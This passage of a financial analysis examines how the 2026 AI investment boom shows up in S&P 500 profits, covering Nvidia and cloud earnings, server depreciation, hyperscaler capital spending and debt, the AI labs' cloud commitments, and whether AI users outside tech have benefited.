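| Chips and equipment | Nvidia | $77.5 billion | $36.0 billion |
| Cloud computing | Amazon Web Services | $17.8 billion | $11.4 billion |
| Cloud computing | Google Cloud | $11.1 billion | $3.6 billion |
| Older businesses | Amazon outside the cloud | $10.3 billion | $6.0 billion |
| Older businesses | Alphabet outside the cloud | $29.5 billion | $27.6 billion |
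| Stakes in other companies | Alphabet | −$8.7 billion | $10.7 billion |

Nvidia's operating profit rose by $41.5 billion, about twice the combined increase at Alphabet and Amazon. But these three companies don't represent all 42, since adding Apple and Meta would increase the share of profits from older businesses, and adding Broadcom and Micron would increase the share from chips.

### Chips, memory and equipment

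In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion, about twice as much as a year earlier, and 93 percent came from data centres. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, was 74.8 percent. After all other costs and taxes, the company kept 56 cents of every dollar of revenue.

Hyperscalers paid $60.1 billion of that revenue, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's filing. If those sales were as profitable as the rest, Nvidia made about $40 billion in operating profit from hyperscalers in three months, roughly what Alphabet earned from all its businesses. Smaller cloud companies and other firms bought another $47.5 billion of data-centre products, almost three times as much as a year earlier.

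Memory makers have gained even faster, because AI processors need a lot of fast memory and few companies can make it. NewEdge Wealth's *The Hand That Feeds* (2026) put Micron's gross margin at 85 percent and its 2026 earnings growth at 830 percent, and attributed both to the hyperscalers' willingness to spend. These margins may not last, because memory prices have often collapsed after manufacturers added capacity. *AI's next act doesn't have to choose* (Gupta and Roberts, 2026) reported that by August investors were already worried about growing supply and pressure on memory prices.

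Pathstone, an investment adviser, wrote in August 2026 that most of the gains in earnings had shifted from the hyperscalers to their suppliers. The results in the table fit that description, but the gains are concentrated in chips and memory. The basket's utilities and capital equipment makers contributed little to the index's earnings growth.

US securities regulators have opened an early-stage inquiry into Nvidia's accounting, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil*. News reports have not established the inquiry's focus, and it may end without charges, so it is not yet a reason to adjust the figures.

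### Cloud computing and the AI labs

Cloud companies rent out computing power, so their customers do not have to buy servers. Sales at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud business, rose 39 percent to $46 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which Amazon (2026) called AWS's fastest growth in nearly five years. AWS brought in 23 percent of Amazon's sales but 63 percent of its operating profit, according to figures in Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026).

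Google Cloud grew even faster. Its revenue doubled to $30.7 billion and its operating profit tripled, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). The cloud unit produced about four fifths of the increase in Alphabet's operating profit.

Some of this money comes from AI labs, which rent large numbers of chips to train and run their models. The labs also give cloud companies a share of their revenue. Cembalest noted in June that OpenAI owes Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue. Anthropic pays Amazon, Microsoft and Google when they resell its models.

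Amazon and Alphabet do not report how much of their cloud profit comes from the labs. Contracts for future work give a rough idea of how important the labs are. According to NewEdge Wealth, OpenAI accounts for 45 percent of Microsoft's cloud backlog, the contracted revenue that Microsoft has not yet earned. The labs' share of current cloud revenue is probably smaller, because many of their largest contracts are recent and cover computing power they will use over several years.

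### Advertising, phones and retail

Alphabet still gets most of its revenue from advertising. Its ad sales rose 11 percent to $82 billion in the third quarter, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng's *Alphabet releases its third-quarter 2026 results* (2026). Amazon's ad sales also rose 11 percent, to $19.6 billion, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). Amazon includes the profit from these ads in its retail results. Meta gets nearly all its revenue from ads, and Apple gets most of its revenue from phones and other devices.

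Unusual costs in 2025 make the profits of these older businesses seem to have grown faster than they did. In the third quarter, Amazon recorded a $2.5 billion settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission, which explains more than half of the later rise in its profit outside the cloud. Alphabet recorded a European antitrust fine of about $3.5 billion in the same quarter. Without the fine, its profit outside the cloud would have fallen over the following year, from about $31 billion to $29.5 billion. This figure also includes the cost of developing Alphabet's AI models, so advertising did not necessarily become less profitable.

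AI may be both helping and hurting the advertising business. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said AI was increasing the number of searches. But growth in search revenue slowed from 19 percent in the first quarter of 2026 to 12 percent in the third, and some investors fear that people will ask chatbots instead of searching, according to Gerut (2026) in *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*.

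Cembalest counts profits from phone sales and advertising toward the AI group, but people would still buy phones and companies would still advertise if data-centre construction stopped. The group therefore depends less on AI than its name suggests.

### Gains on stakes in AI labs

Alphabet and Amazon record gains on their stakes in Anthropic under "other income", outside operating profit. These gains bring in no cash because the companies have not sold any shares.

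In his June report, Cembalest listed several concentration risks, including how much of the hyperscalers' profits came from the rising value of their stakes in AI labs. He cited Goldman Sachs figures showing that other income made up 60 percent of Google's profits in the first quarter of 2026, 51 percent of Amazon's and 27 percent of Nvidia's. These percentages are upper limits for the labs' contribution, since other income also includes interest and gains on investments in other companies.

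Alphabet's gains on stakes in companies including Anthropic and SpaceX grew to $99 billion in the second quarter, according to Ifeng. That was more than twice its operating profit of $40.8 billion. In the third quarter it lost $8.7 billion on these stakes, mainly because SpaceX's share price fell, its finance chief said on a call reported in *Alphabet's SpaceX Bet Wiped 55 Cents Off Its Earnings* (Ehsan, 2026). SpaceX is best known for rockets and satellites, so not all of these gains and losses come from AI labs.

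Nvidia's investment gains have shrunk too. The company reports earnings per share both with and without these gains and some smaller items, such as acquisition costs. Since early 2026 Nvidia has counted employees' stock pay as a cost in both figures, so the difference between them now mostly reflects investment gains.

| Nvidia's quarter ended | Earnings per share | Without investment gains and smaller items | Gap as share of earnings |
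|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | $2.39 | $1.87 | 22% |
| July 2026 | $2.46 | $2.22 | 10% |
| October 2026 | $2.70 | $2.68 | 1% |

Amazon's operating profit rose 61 percent from the third quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026, but its net income fell 2 percent. Net income includes investment gains, and a $9.5 billion gain on Anthropic had raised the 2025 figure.

Microsoft accounts for its stake in OpenAI differently. It owns so much of the lab that it had to count a share of OpenAI's losses as its own, which reduced Microsoft's profit by $3.1 billion in the quarter to September 2025.

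The gains and losses may now become more frequent. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, according to *The Federal Government Is Investigating Nvidia for "Accounting Issues"* (Tangermann, 2026). Owners of a private company usually update its value when it sells new shares, but a listed company has a new price every trading day. A low price at the end of December would reduce Anthropic's shareholders' profits for the fourth quarter, even if its business were doing well.

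### One company's spending is another company's profit

When Microsoft buys servers, the seller records the whole sale as revenue on delivery, while Microsoft deducts the cost gradually through depreciation. The purchase therefore raises the two companies' combined profit at first and lowers it later.

In a made-up example, hyperscalers buy $100 billion of servers every year and write off each purchase evenly over five years. Their suppliers keep $60 billion of each year's sales as profit. The table shows how these purchases change each group's profits, excluding anything the hyperscalers earn from using the servers. The last column shows what happens if purchases grow by 50 percent a year instead.

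| Year | Suppliers' profit | Hyperscalers' depreciation | Change in combined profit | Change if purchases grow 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60 billion | $20 billion | +$40 billion | +$40 billion |
| 2 | $60 billion | $40 billion | +$20 billion | +$40 billion |
| 3 | $60 billion | $60 billion | 0 | +$40 billion |
| 4 | $60 billion | $80 billion | −$20 billion | +$40 billion |
| 5 | $60 billion | $100 billion | −$40 billion | +$40 billion |

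If the hyperscalers buy the same amount every year, the suppliers' profit stays the same, but the hyperscalers' depreciation rises as they have more servers to write off. From the fifth year on, they write off $100 billion a year, and the two groups' combined profit stays $40 billion lower, the amount the suppliers spend each year to make the servers. For the two groups together to break even, the servers must bring in at least $40 billion a year after electricity and other running costs.

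If purchases grow by 50 percent a year, combined profit is still $40 billion higher in the fifth year, because the suppliers' profit comes from that year's large orders while much of the depreciation comes from the smaller orders of earlier years. Actual spending has grown faster than in the example. According to NewEdge Wealth, analysts in June 2026 expected the hyperscalers' capital spending to rise by nearly 90 percent that year. The timing effect is therefore probably still raising the basket's profits, though it would reverse if spending stopped growing.

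The 60 percent profit margin is realistic for Nvidia, whose operating profit was 67 percent of revenue in the latest quarter, but too high for many other suppliers. Companies that assemble servers earn much less on each sale, and some of the money goes to companies outside the S&P 500, such as TSMC. On the other hand, Nvidia sells chips to foreign companies and governments, whose depreciation never reduces the index's profits. And hyperscalers write off buildings over decades, so the costs of a data centre appear more slowly than in the example.

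The 42 companies' share of profit growth is not independent of their share of investment growth, because some of them buy from others in the group. When Microsoft buys $1 billion of chips from Nvidia, the group's capital spending rises by $1 billion and its operating profit rises by about $670 million. Cembalest's January figures attribute 66 percent of earnings growth and 71 percent of growth in capital spending and R&D to the group, and some of the same purchases contribute to both. Rising profits also tend to raise share prices, so the group's share of returns is not fully independent either.

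### How long do AI chips last?

A company's yearly depreciation charge depends on how long it expects to use its servers. Investors disagree about whether the hyperscalers' estimates are realistic.

Microsoft in 2022 and Alphabet in 2023 lengthened the assumed life of their servers from four years to six. In early 2025, Meta lengthened its estimate for most of its servers to five and a half years, which it expected to lower that year's depreciation by about $2.9 billion. Around the same time, Amazon shortened its estimate for some servers from six years to five because AI technology was changing quickly, and expected this to lower that year's operating profit by about $0.7 billion. Both companies buy large numbers of AI chips, so their opposite decisions show how much these estimates depend on judgment.

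The next table shows how the choice affects a $100 billion purchase. The last column uses the suppliers' profit from the earlier example.

| Assumed life of the servers | Yearly depreciation | First-year change in combined profit |
|---|---|---|
| Six years | $16.7 billion | +$43.3 billion |
| Five years | $20 billion | +$40 billion |
| Four years | $25 billion | +$35 billion |
| Three years | $33.3 billion | +$26.7 billion |

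Depreciating the servers over fewer years does not change their total cost. It also does not affect cash, because the hyperscalers have already paid for them. With constant purchases and three-year lives, combined profit is $26.7 billion higher in the first year, $6.7 billion lower in the second and $40 billion lower from the third year on. With five-year lives, it reaches the same low point two years later.

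Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the US mortgage market before the 2008 financial crisis, argued in November 2025 that AI chips stay competitive for only two to three years. He estimated that large technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Nvidia releases new chips about once a year, and they do more computing per unit of electricity, so a data centre with limited power may earn more by replacing an old chip that still works.

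Other evidence suggests that older chips keep their value for longer. They can still run finished models after newer chips have replaced them for training the most advanced ones, and Cembalest noted in June that running models now takes up most AI computing. In November 2025, CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia's chips, said that when a contract for some of its H100 chips ended, it rented them out again at 95 percent of the original price. CoreWeave has an interest in long chip lives because it writes off its servers over six years. But Gupta and Roberts wrote in August 2026 that cloud companies were renewing old contracts at higher prices, which would be difficult if older chips had become useless.

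All this evidence comes from a period of shortage, when customers who cannot get the newest chips rent older ones. Nvidia began shipping the H100 in late 2022, so the oldest have been in use for only about four years. Nobody yet knows how much rent a five-year-old H100 will bring in when newer chips are easy to get. An assumed life of six years therefore looks optimistic, but the strong demand for older chips makes Burry's estimate of two to three years look too short.

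Shorter server lives could reduce profits substantially without wiping them out. Alphabet's capital spending was $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If 60 percent of that went to servers, a year of spending at that rate would include about $123 billion of servers. Writing them off over three years instead of six would add about $21 billion a year to Alphabet's costs, roughly an eighth of its operating profit at the current rate. A second and third year of similar purchases would each add about another $21 billion to annual costs.

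### How the companies respond

The hyperscalers reply that their cloud businesses are very profitable even after depreciation. AWS kept 39 percent of its sales as operating profit in the third quarter of 2026, up from 35 percent a year earlier, and Google Cloud's margin rose from 24 to 36 percent. If depreciation were growing much faster than revenue, these margins would probably be falling.

But the cloud companies' margins do not yet include all the costs of recent spending, because depreciation starts only when a company begins using the equipment. Alphabet's capital spending in the latest quarter was more than double that of a year earlier, so much of the resulting depreciation is still to come. The cloud companies will need revenue to grow fast to keep their margins.

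Amazon expects that growth to continue. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October that customers were taking up new capacity almost as fast as Amazon installed it (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Jassy expects AWS sales to grow by about 40 percent in each of the next two years. Gupta and Roberts found that revenue at the three largest cloud providers was up 48 percent in the second quarter and that backlogs were near $1.7 trillion. They concluded that demand could exceed capacity for several years.

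Suppliers have large order books too. In the spring of 2026, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, put demand for two generations of its chips at $1 trillion or more through 2027. During the latest quarter, Nvidia raised its supply commitments from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer. These commitments suggest Nvidia expects strong sales, but they could become a burden if customers cut orders. The company expects its gross margin to fall to 71 or 72 percent next quarter, which is still very high.

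Pathstone expects order backlogs to protect suppliers in the near term but warns that suppliers could suffer if AI does not raise productivity before a wave of new capacity opens. The cloud companies' backlogs also depend heavily on OpenAI and Anthropic, which will need far more money than they now earn to pay for their orders.

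## Who pays for the investment, and what must it earn?

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta do most of the 42 companies' investing. They plan capital spending of up to $740 billion in 2026, according to company figures in Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (2026), up from just over $200 billion in 2024 (Fortune, April 2026).

| Company | 2025 | Latest plan for 2026 | Increase |
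|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $131 billion | $220 billion | 68% |
| Alphabet | $91 billion | up to $205 billion | up to 125% |
| Microsoft | $118 billion | about $170 billion | 44% |
| Meta | $72 billion | up to $145 billion | up to 101% |
| Total | $412 billion | up to $740 billion | up to 80% |

The 2025 figures for Amazon, Alphabet and Meta come from their annual results. Microsoft's financial year ends in June, so its figure of $118 billion is an estimate. It is based on Microsoft's June 2026 expectation that it would spend $190 billion in the calendar year, 61 percent more than in 2025 (Estrada, 2026, *AI spending boom accelerates as Big Tech pours trillions into infrastructure*). Microsoft's latest figure for 2026 is lower, but the company may have changed what it counts, for example by leaving out some leased equipment.

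In February, the four companies' spending forecasts added up to about $650 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (2026). The expected total had risen to $745 billion by the end of July, according to Morales's *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (2026), and it has hardly changed since.

Few other companies spend on this scale. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI and is not one of the 42, plans to spend up to $88 billion. In August, analysts expected the four hyperscalers and Oracle to spend a combined $791 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027, according to Gupta and Roberts. Some of this spending has little to do with AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses.

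### From cash to debt

Until late 2025, the companies paid for most of this investment with their own cash. Cembalest calculated in January that the 28 direct AI companies made up half of the S&P 500's value but only 5 percent of its net debt (debt minus cash and securities). Many had more cash than debt. By contrast, most of the technology companies that borrowed during the dot-com boom had no free cash flow, and some had no revenue, an investor at the asset manager Nuveen told Fortune (2026) in March.

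A company can have low net debt even if it has borrowed heavily. One that owes bondholders $50 billion and has $50 billion in cash has no net debt. But it could repay its lenders immediately, which few dot-com companies could have done.

In 2026 the hyperscalers' spending outgrew the cash coming in. The usual measure of this is free cash flow, the cash left from running the business after capital spending. In its second year, the bicycle-bell company earned a profit of $1.5 million after deducting $300,000 of depreciation. Depreciation uses no cash that year, so the business brought in $1.8 million. The company then paid $3 million for its machine, so its free cash flow was minus $1.2 million even though its profit rose.

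Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX were all in this position in the third quarter of 2026, while Microsoft still had cash to spare. Meta's free cash flow had already fallen 91 percent in the second quarter, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI*. Microsoft would have had to spend almost $183 billion in the year to June to use up the cash from its operations.

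A company with negative free cash flow has to draw on its savings, borrow or sell shares. Gupta and Roberts expected the hyperscalers to issue $150 billion to $200 billion of debt in 2026. Most can afford this debt. In June, Cembalest found that their debts were still low relative to their profits, except at Oracle.

Lenders have become more careful since then. *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026) reports that worldwide borrowing for AI projects fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, and names Oracle, the Japanese investor SoftBank and smaller cloud companies as the borrowers facing tighter markets. Monthly totals vary widely because a few very large deals dominate them, so one weak month does not show that the money has run out.

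### Oracle borrows to serve one customer

Oracle must build data centres before OpenAI, its main customer, pays to use them. OpenAI agreed to pay Oracle $60 billion a year for computing power. When Cembalest described the deal in January, OpenAI did not yet earn that much and Oracle had not built the data centres. The data centres will need 4.5 gigawatts of electricity, roughly the output of four nuclear plants.

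Oracle generates much less spare cash than the four hyperscalers, so in 2025 it began to borrow heavily through bonds, bank loans and loans tied to particular projects. Investors grew worried. Between September and the end of the year, Oracle's shares fell about 35 percent, and the extra interest lenders demand for the risk of holding its debt rose by 0.9 percentage points. That increase would add $90 million a year to the interest on $10 billion of new bonds.

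Oracle told investors in October 2026 that it expects free cash flow to turn positive again in 2028, according to IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), a Chinese news report. Until then, it wants suppliers to finance part of its equipment and customers to pay in advance. Both would reduce Oracle's borrowing, but the suppliers and customers would have to find the money earlier. If OpenAI pays in advance, for instance, it must raise more from its investors before it has the computing power to sell.

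### How Meta financed Hyperion

Meta could easily have borrowed the money for Hyperion, a data-centre complex in Louisiana, in its own name. Instead it used an arrangement that keeps the debt off its balance sheet, the statement of what a company owns and owes. Cembalest's January report explains how it works:

1. Meta and Blue Owl, an investment firm, set up a separate company to own the complex. Blue Owl has 80 percent of it and Meta has 20 percent.
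2. Blue Owl's side borrowed $27 billion to pay for construction.
3. Meta agreed to rent the complex from 2029, when it should be finished. The leases last only four years, but Meta can renew them.
4. Meta guaranteed the value of the complex for the first 20 years. If Meta moves out and a sale brings in too little to repay the lenders, Meta pays the difference.

The guarantee makes the loan safe enough for lenders, who would otherwise depend on a tenant that can leave after four years. If Meta left when the debt was $20 billion and the complex sold for only $12 billion, Meta would owe the $8 billion difference. The guarantee shrinks over time but always exceeds the remaining debt.

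The rating agency S&P does not count the $27 billion as Meta's debt. Instead, in 2029 it will add the value of eight years of rent to Meta's debt, which is too little to threaten the company's high credit rating. S&P also leaves out the guarantee, because it expects the complex to stay worth more than the guaranteed amount. That depends on what a buyer would pay for a used data centre, and the price could be low if many companies wanted to sell at the same time.

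Cembalest argued that investors should treat the loan as Meta's, even though it is not on the company's balance sheet. With the loan included, Meta's net debt at the end of 2025 was 63 percent of its yearly profit before interest, tax and depreciation. Without Hyperion it was 37 percent, and at the start of the year Meta had more cash than debt. The median for S&P 500 companies is about 200 percent, so Meta's debt was still comparatively low. Keeping the debt off the balance sheet also means paying an interest rate about one percentage point higher than on Meta's own bonds, an extra cost that Cembalest put at $3.5 billion over the life of the deal.

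### Promises that are not yet debts

Hyperion is small compared with what the largest companies have since promised to pay. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future purchases and rent, according to a Bloomberg count cited in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). Alphabet had committed more than $1 trillion, almost eight times as much as a year earlier. Meta had committed more than $800 billion, nearly half of it for data-centre leases that had not started.

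About $1.3 trillion of the total is rent and $1.9 trillion is other purchases, IT之家 reported. The rent has grown quickly. In early August, the same five companies had $1.09 trillion in leases that had not yet begun, nearly four times the $285 billion of lease debts already on their balance sheets, according to Murugaboopathy's *AI data-centre race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech* (Reuters, 2026).

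A lease appears on the tenant's balance sheet only when the tenant can start using the building. Suppose a cloud company signs a 15-year lease in 2026, at $1 billion a year, for a data centre that opens in 2028. It has promised to pay $15 billion, but its balance sheet shows none of this until the data centre opens. It then records a debt of about $10 billion, which is what the 15 payments are worth that day at 5 percent interest.

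The landlord has to pay for construction and usually borrows against the rent it expects. Its lenders therefore rely on the cloud company's promise to pay that rent, even though they have lent the cloud company nothing. Some large technology companies also promise to pay if a weaker customer cannot, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026).

The $3 trillion is a poor measure of AI spending. It includes films and other content that Amazon and Alphabet have agreed to license, as well as spending on Meta's consumer devices. Some payments are due within months and others over as long as 30 years. The total also overlaps with the companies' yearly capital spending plans, because the cost of servers Alphabet has promised to buy becomes part of its capital spending when they arrive. Rent often never counts as capital spending, so the $740 billion planned for 2026 understates how much computing capacity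 the four companies are taking on.

Morgan Stanley found a similar total for a different group. Seven companies, including Nvidia, had about $3 trillion of commitments that weren't on their balance sheets, in addition to $770 billion of debts and leases that were, according to Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026).

### What JPMorgan's research department expects

In June 2026, J.P. Morgan Global Research increased its forecast for global spending on AI-related capital projects through 2030 from $5.1 trillion to $5.5 trillion. It expected borrowers to raise $4.1 trillion of debt for the build-out, equal to about three quarters of the spending, as Estrada (2026) reported in *What bubble?*.

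The debt forecast rose because lenders were covering more of each project. Loans averaged over 85 percent of a project's cost, and some exceeded 90 percent. At 85 percent, a developer building a $1 billion data centre puts in $150 million of its own money. The bank expected companies with good credit ratings to account for more than $2.1 trillion of the debt over five years.

The bank forecast that the hyperscalers' capital spending would be $650 billion in 2026 and more than $1.1 trillion in 2027. The 2026 forecast already looks too low, since four companies alone now plan to spend up to $740 billion. For 2027, the bank expected the hyperscalers' operations to bring in more than $900 billion in cash, which would leave them roughly $200 billion short of their capital spending before they paid any dividends.

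That shortfall is less than a fifth of the hyperscalers' spending, so it cannot explain why debt would equal three quarters of the worldwide total. Developers and smaller cloud companies have less cash and would have to do much of the borrowing. The bank's analysts also think the large companies are borrowing by choice, because they can get good terms and repay the debt later.

Unless much of the hyperscalers' spending goes to things other than AI, the bank also seems to expect it to level off after 2027. If they spent $650 billion in 2026 and $1.1 trillion in each of the next four years, the total by the end of 2030 would be $5.05 trillion, or 92 percent of the worldwide forecast.

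The $4.1 trillion is about $68 billion a month over five years. Borrowing was well above that pace in June 2026 but only a third of that pace in September. If lenders stay as cautious as they were in September, the companies will have to use more of their own cash or some of the data centres will not be built.

### OpenAI and Anthropic owe half the backlog

The cloud companies can justify much of their building with signed orders, but about half of those orders come from two customers. The table uses figures that Cembalest published in June from the news site The Information.

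| Cloud provider | Owed by OpenAI | Owed by Anthropic | Owed by other customers | The two labs' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $280 billion | $30 billion | $317 billion | 49% |
| Oracle | $300 billion | – | $253 billion | 54% |
| Google | – | $200 billion | $268 billion | 43% |
| Amazon | $138 billion | $100 billion | $226 billion | 51% |
| Total | $718 billion | $330 billion | $1,064 billion | 50% |

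The labs have kept ordering computing capacity. Between April and June 2026, Anthropic signed contracts for 10.8 gigawatts, more than five times what it had before.

Their revenue is much smaller than these commitments, though it has grown fast. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue (a year's revenue at the current rate) of $100 billion, by the writer Benjamin Todd's count in *AI wasn't overhyped* (2026). Fortune reported in December that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. Under its contract with Oracle alone, OpenAI must pay $60 billion a year once the data centres are running.

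If the labs paid the $1.05 trillion in equal parts over six years, they would pay $175 billion a year. That is 75 percent more than their combined revenue in July, and it excludes salaries and other costs. The actual payments start lower and rise as new data centres open, so the labs have some time to increase their revenue.

Until then, investors pay the difference. Anthropic announced more than $95 billion of share sales in the first half of 2026. OpenAI has forecast that it will stop using up cash in 2029 or 2030, and Anthropic has forecast that it will do so in 2028. Cembalest called such projections speculative. In January he described OpenAI as "arguably the biggest individual corporate risk to the whole AI story".

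The labs make money on each sale. Anthropic kept 44 percent of its revenue after the direct cost of providing its service, and OpenAI kept 42 percent. But they must also pay to train new models, and competition limits how far they can raise prices. In June, Cembalest compared models on one set of test questions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 cost $3,700 to run and scored 56, while a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek cost $186 and scored 44. Businesses that can manage with the weaker model have a strong reason to switch. They may still run it on Amazon's or Microsoft's servers, so a loss for the labs would only partly be a loss for the cloud companies.

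### How much profit would be enough?

Cembalest's January report lists four risks to the AI companies, and he considered a "metaverse moment" the most immediate. Meta had spent heavily on the metaverse, its plan for virtual worlds, with little to show for it. When investors lost patience with such spending in 2022, seven of the largest technology stocks lost half their value, although rising interest rates also hurt them. The four hyperscalers had spent $1.3 trillion on capital projects and R&D since late 2022, and Cembalest worried that the resulting profits might never match that sum.

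He did not say how much profit would be enough, and noted that Microsoft was the only one of the four to report its AI revenue separately. A rough estimate for the $740 billion planned for 2026 assumes that 60 percent goes to servers that last six years, the rest goes to buildings and power equipment that last 20 years, and investors want a return of 10 percent a year. The year's purchases must then bring in about $137 billion a year after electricity and other running costs. If the servers last only three years, the figure is $213 billion.

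Those amounts cover a single year of investment. If the companies spent $740 billion every year and servers lasted six years, the required income would rise to about $820 billion a year by the sixth year.

In January 2026, Goldman Sachs analyst Ben Snider estimated that large technology companies had been earning two or three times as much as they invested (Edwards, 2026, *AI may generate only half the profit needed to justify the investment*). At the time, analysts expected the companies' capital spending to average $500 billion a year from 2025 to 2027. To maintain their past returns, the companies would need profits of more than $1 trillion a year, over twice the $450 billion that analysts expected for 2026.

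Profits have since beaten that expectation, but they are still far below $1 trillion. At their third-quarter 2026 rate, Alphabet and Amazon together make about $275 billion a year in operating profit. Microsoft earned nearly $134 billion in its latest financial year. Even if Meta earned $100 billion, the four would make about $510 billion. This estimate is generous because the figures for Alphabet and Amazon are before tax. It excludes gains on stakes in AI labs.

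The required profit has also risen. Snider expected spending growth to slow in 2026, but it sped up from about 70 percent in 2025 to as much as 80 percent. If the hyperscalers spend $1 trillion in 2027, their spending will average about $720 billion a year from 2025 to 2027, and by Goldman's method they would then need more than $1.4 trillion of profit a year.

Goldman's test is hard to pass because it requires the companies to stay as profitable as they were when they mainly sold software and advertising. They could fall well short of $1.4 trillion and still recover their costs, but shareholders would be disappointed because today's share prices are based on expectations of high returns. Snider thought it increasingly unlikely that all of the market's current leaders would earn enough to reward people who buy their shares now.

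The consultancy Bain estimated that the build-out would need $2 trillion of AI revenue a year by 2030, according to *Data-Center Buildout Goes Big*. At their third-quarter rate, Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses together bring in about $307 billion a year, including plenty from non-AI computing. If that revenue grew for four more years at 48 percent a year, the rate at which the three largest cloud providers grew in the year to mid-2026, it would reach about $1.5 trillion a year.

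### The case for optimism

Gupta and Roberts argued in August that AI was starting to pay for itself. Cloud contracts renewed at higher prices bring in more cash for the next round of building, so the hyperscalers would need less debt over time. Amazon's and Google's cloud units are growing fast and their margins are rising, which supports this argument.

So far, spending has grown faster than the income from it. In the third quarter, operating profit at Amazon's and Alphabet's cloud units was $13.9 billion higher than a year earlier, or about $56 billion annualized. The two companies plan to raise their capital spending by about $200 billion in 2026. Operating profit understates the cash available because companies deduct depreciation from it, but both still had negative free cash flow that quarter.

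Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has answered this objection by pointing to AWS, the company's cloud business. Amazon spent for years on its first cloud data centres before customers filled them and the spending paid off. The Next Web pointed out that AWS in its early years cost a small fraction of what companies are spending now. Amazon could have written off the project and carried on as a retailer.

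Tax law also helps, because since 2025 US companies have been able to deduct the full cost of equipment from taxable profits in the year they buy it. At the federal tax rate of 21 percent, a $100 billion purchase cuts that year's tax by $21 billion, compared with $3.5 billion if the company had to spread the deduction over six years. The government gets most of the money back through higher taxes later, so in effect it is lending the companies part of the cost interest-free.

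The investment bank Piper Sandler cited this tax break in January when it predicted that technology spending would keep rising. It also said spending was not yet too high relative to the size of the economy. That claim is harder to defend now, because Parekh put the peak of AI investment at 3.6 percent of US economic output, compared with 2.2 percent for the railways and 1.1 percent for the internet and telecoms boom.

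The strongest reason for optimism is that demand for computing could grow enormously. In January, Cembalest gave an example, which he said was not a forecast, in which five billion people each use 1.6 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads or writes) a day. Serving them would take 23 to 92 gigawatts of AI data centres, compared with about 20 in the world at the time. Businesses, robots and the training of new models would need additional capacity.

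But people would use 1.6 million tokens a day only if they were cheap. At the prices of the time, that many tokens cost about $300 a month, so five billion users would have had to pay $18 trillion a year, more than half of what the US economy produces. To bring in Bain's $2 trillion a year, each user would have to pay about $33 a month. Many people in rich countries already pay that much for a phone contract, but it is a large sum for most of the world's internet users.

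## Has the rest of the S&P 500 gained from AI?

Bain thinks the AI build-out needs $2 trillion a year in revenue, which customers will pay only if they find AI worth that much. Many of those customers are among the 458 or so S&P 500 companies outside JPMorgan's basket. These companies' profits have grown, but there is little evidence so far that using AI is the reason.

### AI suppliers and AI users

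In October 2026, J.P. Morgan Asset Management sorted nearly all S&P 500 companies into suppliers of AI and heavy, medium and light users of it. It compared each group's profits over the latest 12 months with the same figure for March 2023, which it set at 100. The table shows the results as Mon Guide Finance reported them. The last column gives the equivalent yearly growth over three and a half years.

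| Group | Companies | Earnings (March 2023 = 100) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI suppliers | 55 | about 410 | 50% |
| Heavy users | 190 | about 125 | 7% |
| Medium users | 165 | about 130 | 8% |
| Light users | 88 | just under 100 | about zero |

The suppliers' profits have more than quadrupled, while heavy users' profits have risen by a quarter. Some of the suppliers' increase may be unrealized investment gains. If Alphabet and Amazon are among the 55, the total includes their gains on stakes in Anthropic and other companies.

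Heavy users of AI are slightly behind medium users, when they should have pulled ahead if using AI raised profits a lot. Both groups have done much better than light users, which could be a sign that AI helps or could reflect differences between industries. J.P. Morgan's *S&P 500 earnings* (2026) reports that technology, communications and financial companies were the most likely to mention AI on their calls with investors in the spring. Utilities, makers of materials and sellers of everyday goods were the least likely.

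If AI use follows the same pattern, the comparison is partly between banks and chemical makers. Banks can earn more when interest rates rise, whether or not they use AI. Chemical and metal producers depend on commodity prices, which were high in 2022 after Russia invaded Ukraine. The starting figure for March 2023 covers most of 2022, so these producers' later profits look weak by comparison.

The size of the companies matters too, because the comparison uses each group's combined profits. Suppose a group has one company that earns $40 billion and nine that earn $1 billion each. If the nine small companies double their profits and the large one's profit falls by 10 percent, the group's total rises by only 10 percent, from $49 billion to $54 billion.

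The results also depend on what counts as "use", which Mon Guide Finance does not explain. An analyst could measure how often executives mention AI, how much a company spends on it or how many employees work with it. Mentions would be a poor measure, since executives at 337 companies, about two thirds of the index, brought up AI on their first-quarter calls. Even with a good measure, profit growth could be a cause of AI use rather than a result, because companies with growing profits can afford to buy more AI.

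### Slok's "zero financial payoff"

In October 2026, Apollo's chief economist, Torsten Slok, wrote in *No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector* that AI had delivered "zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech".

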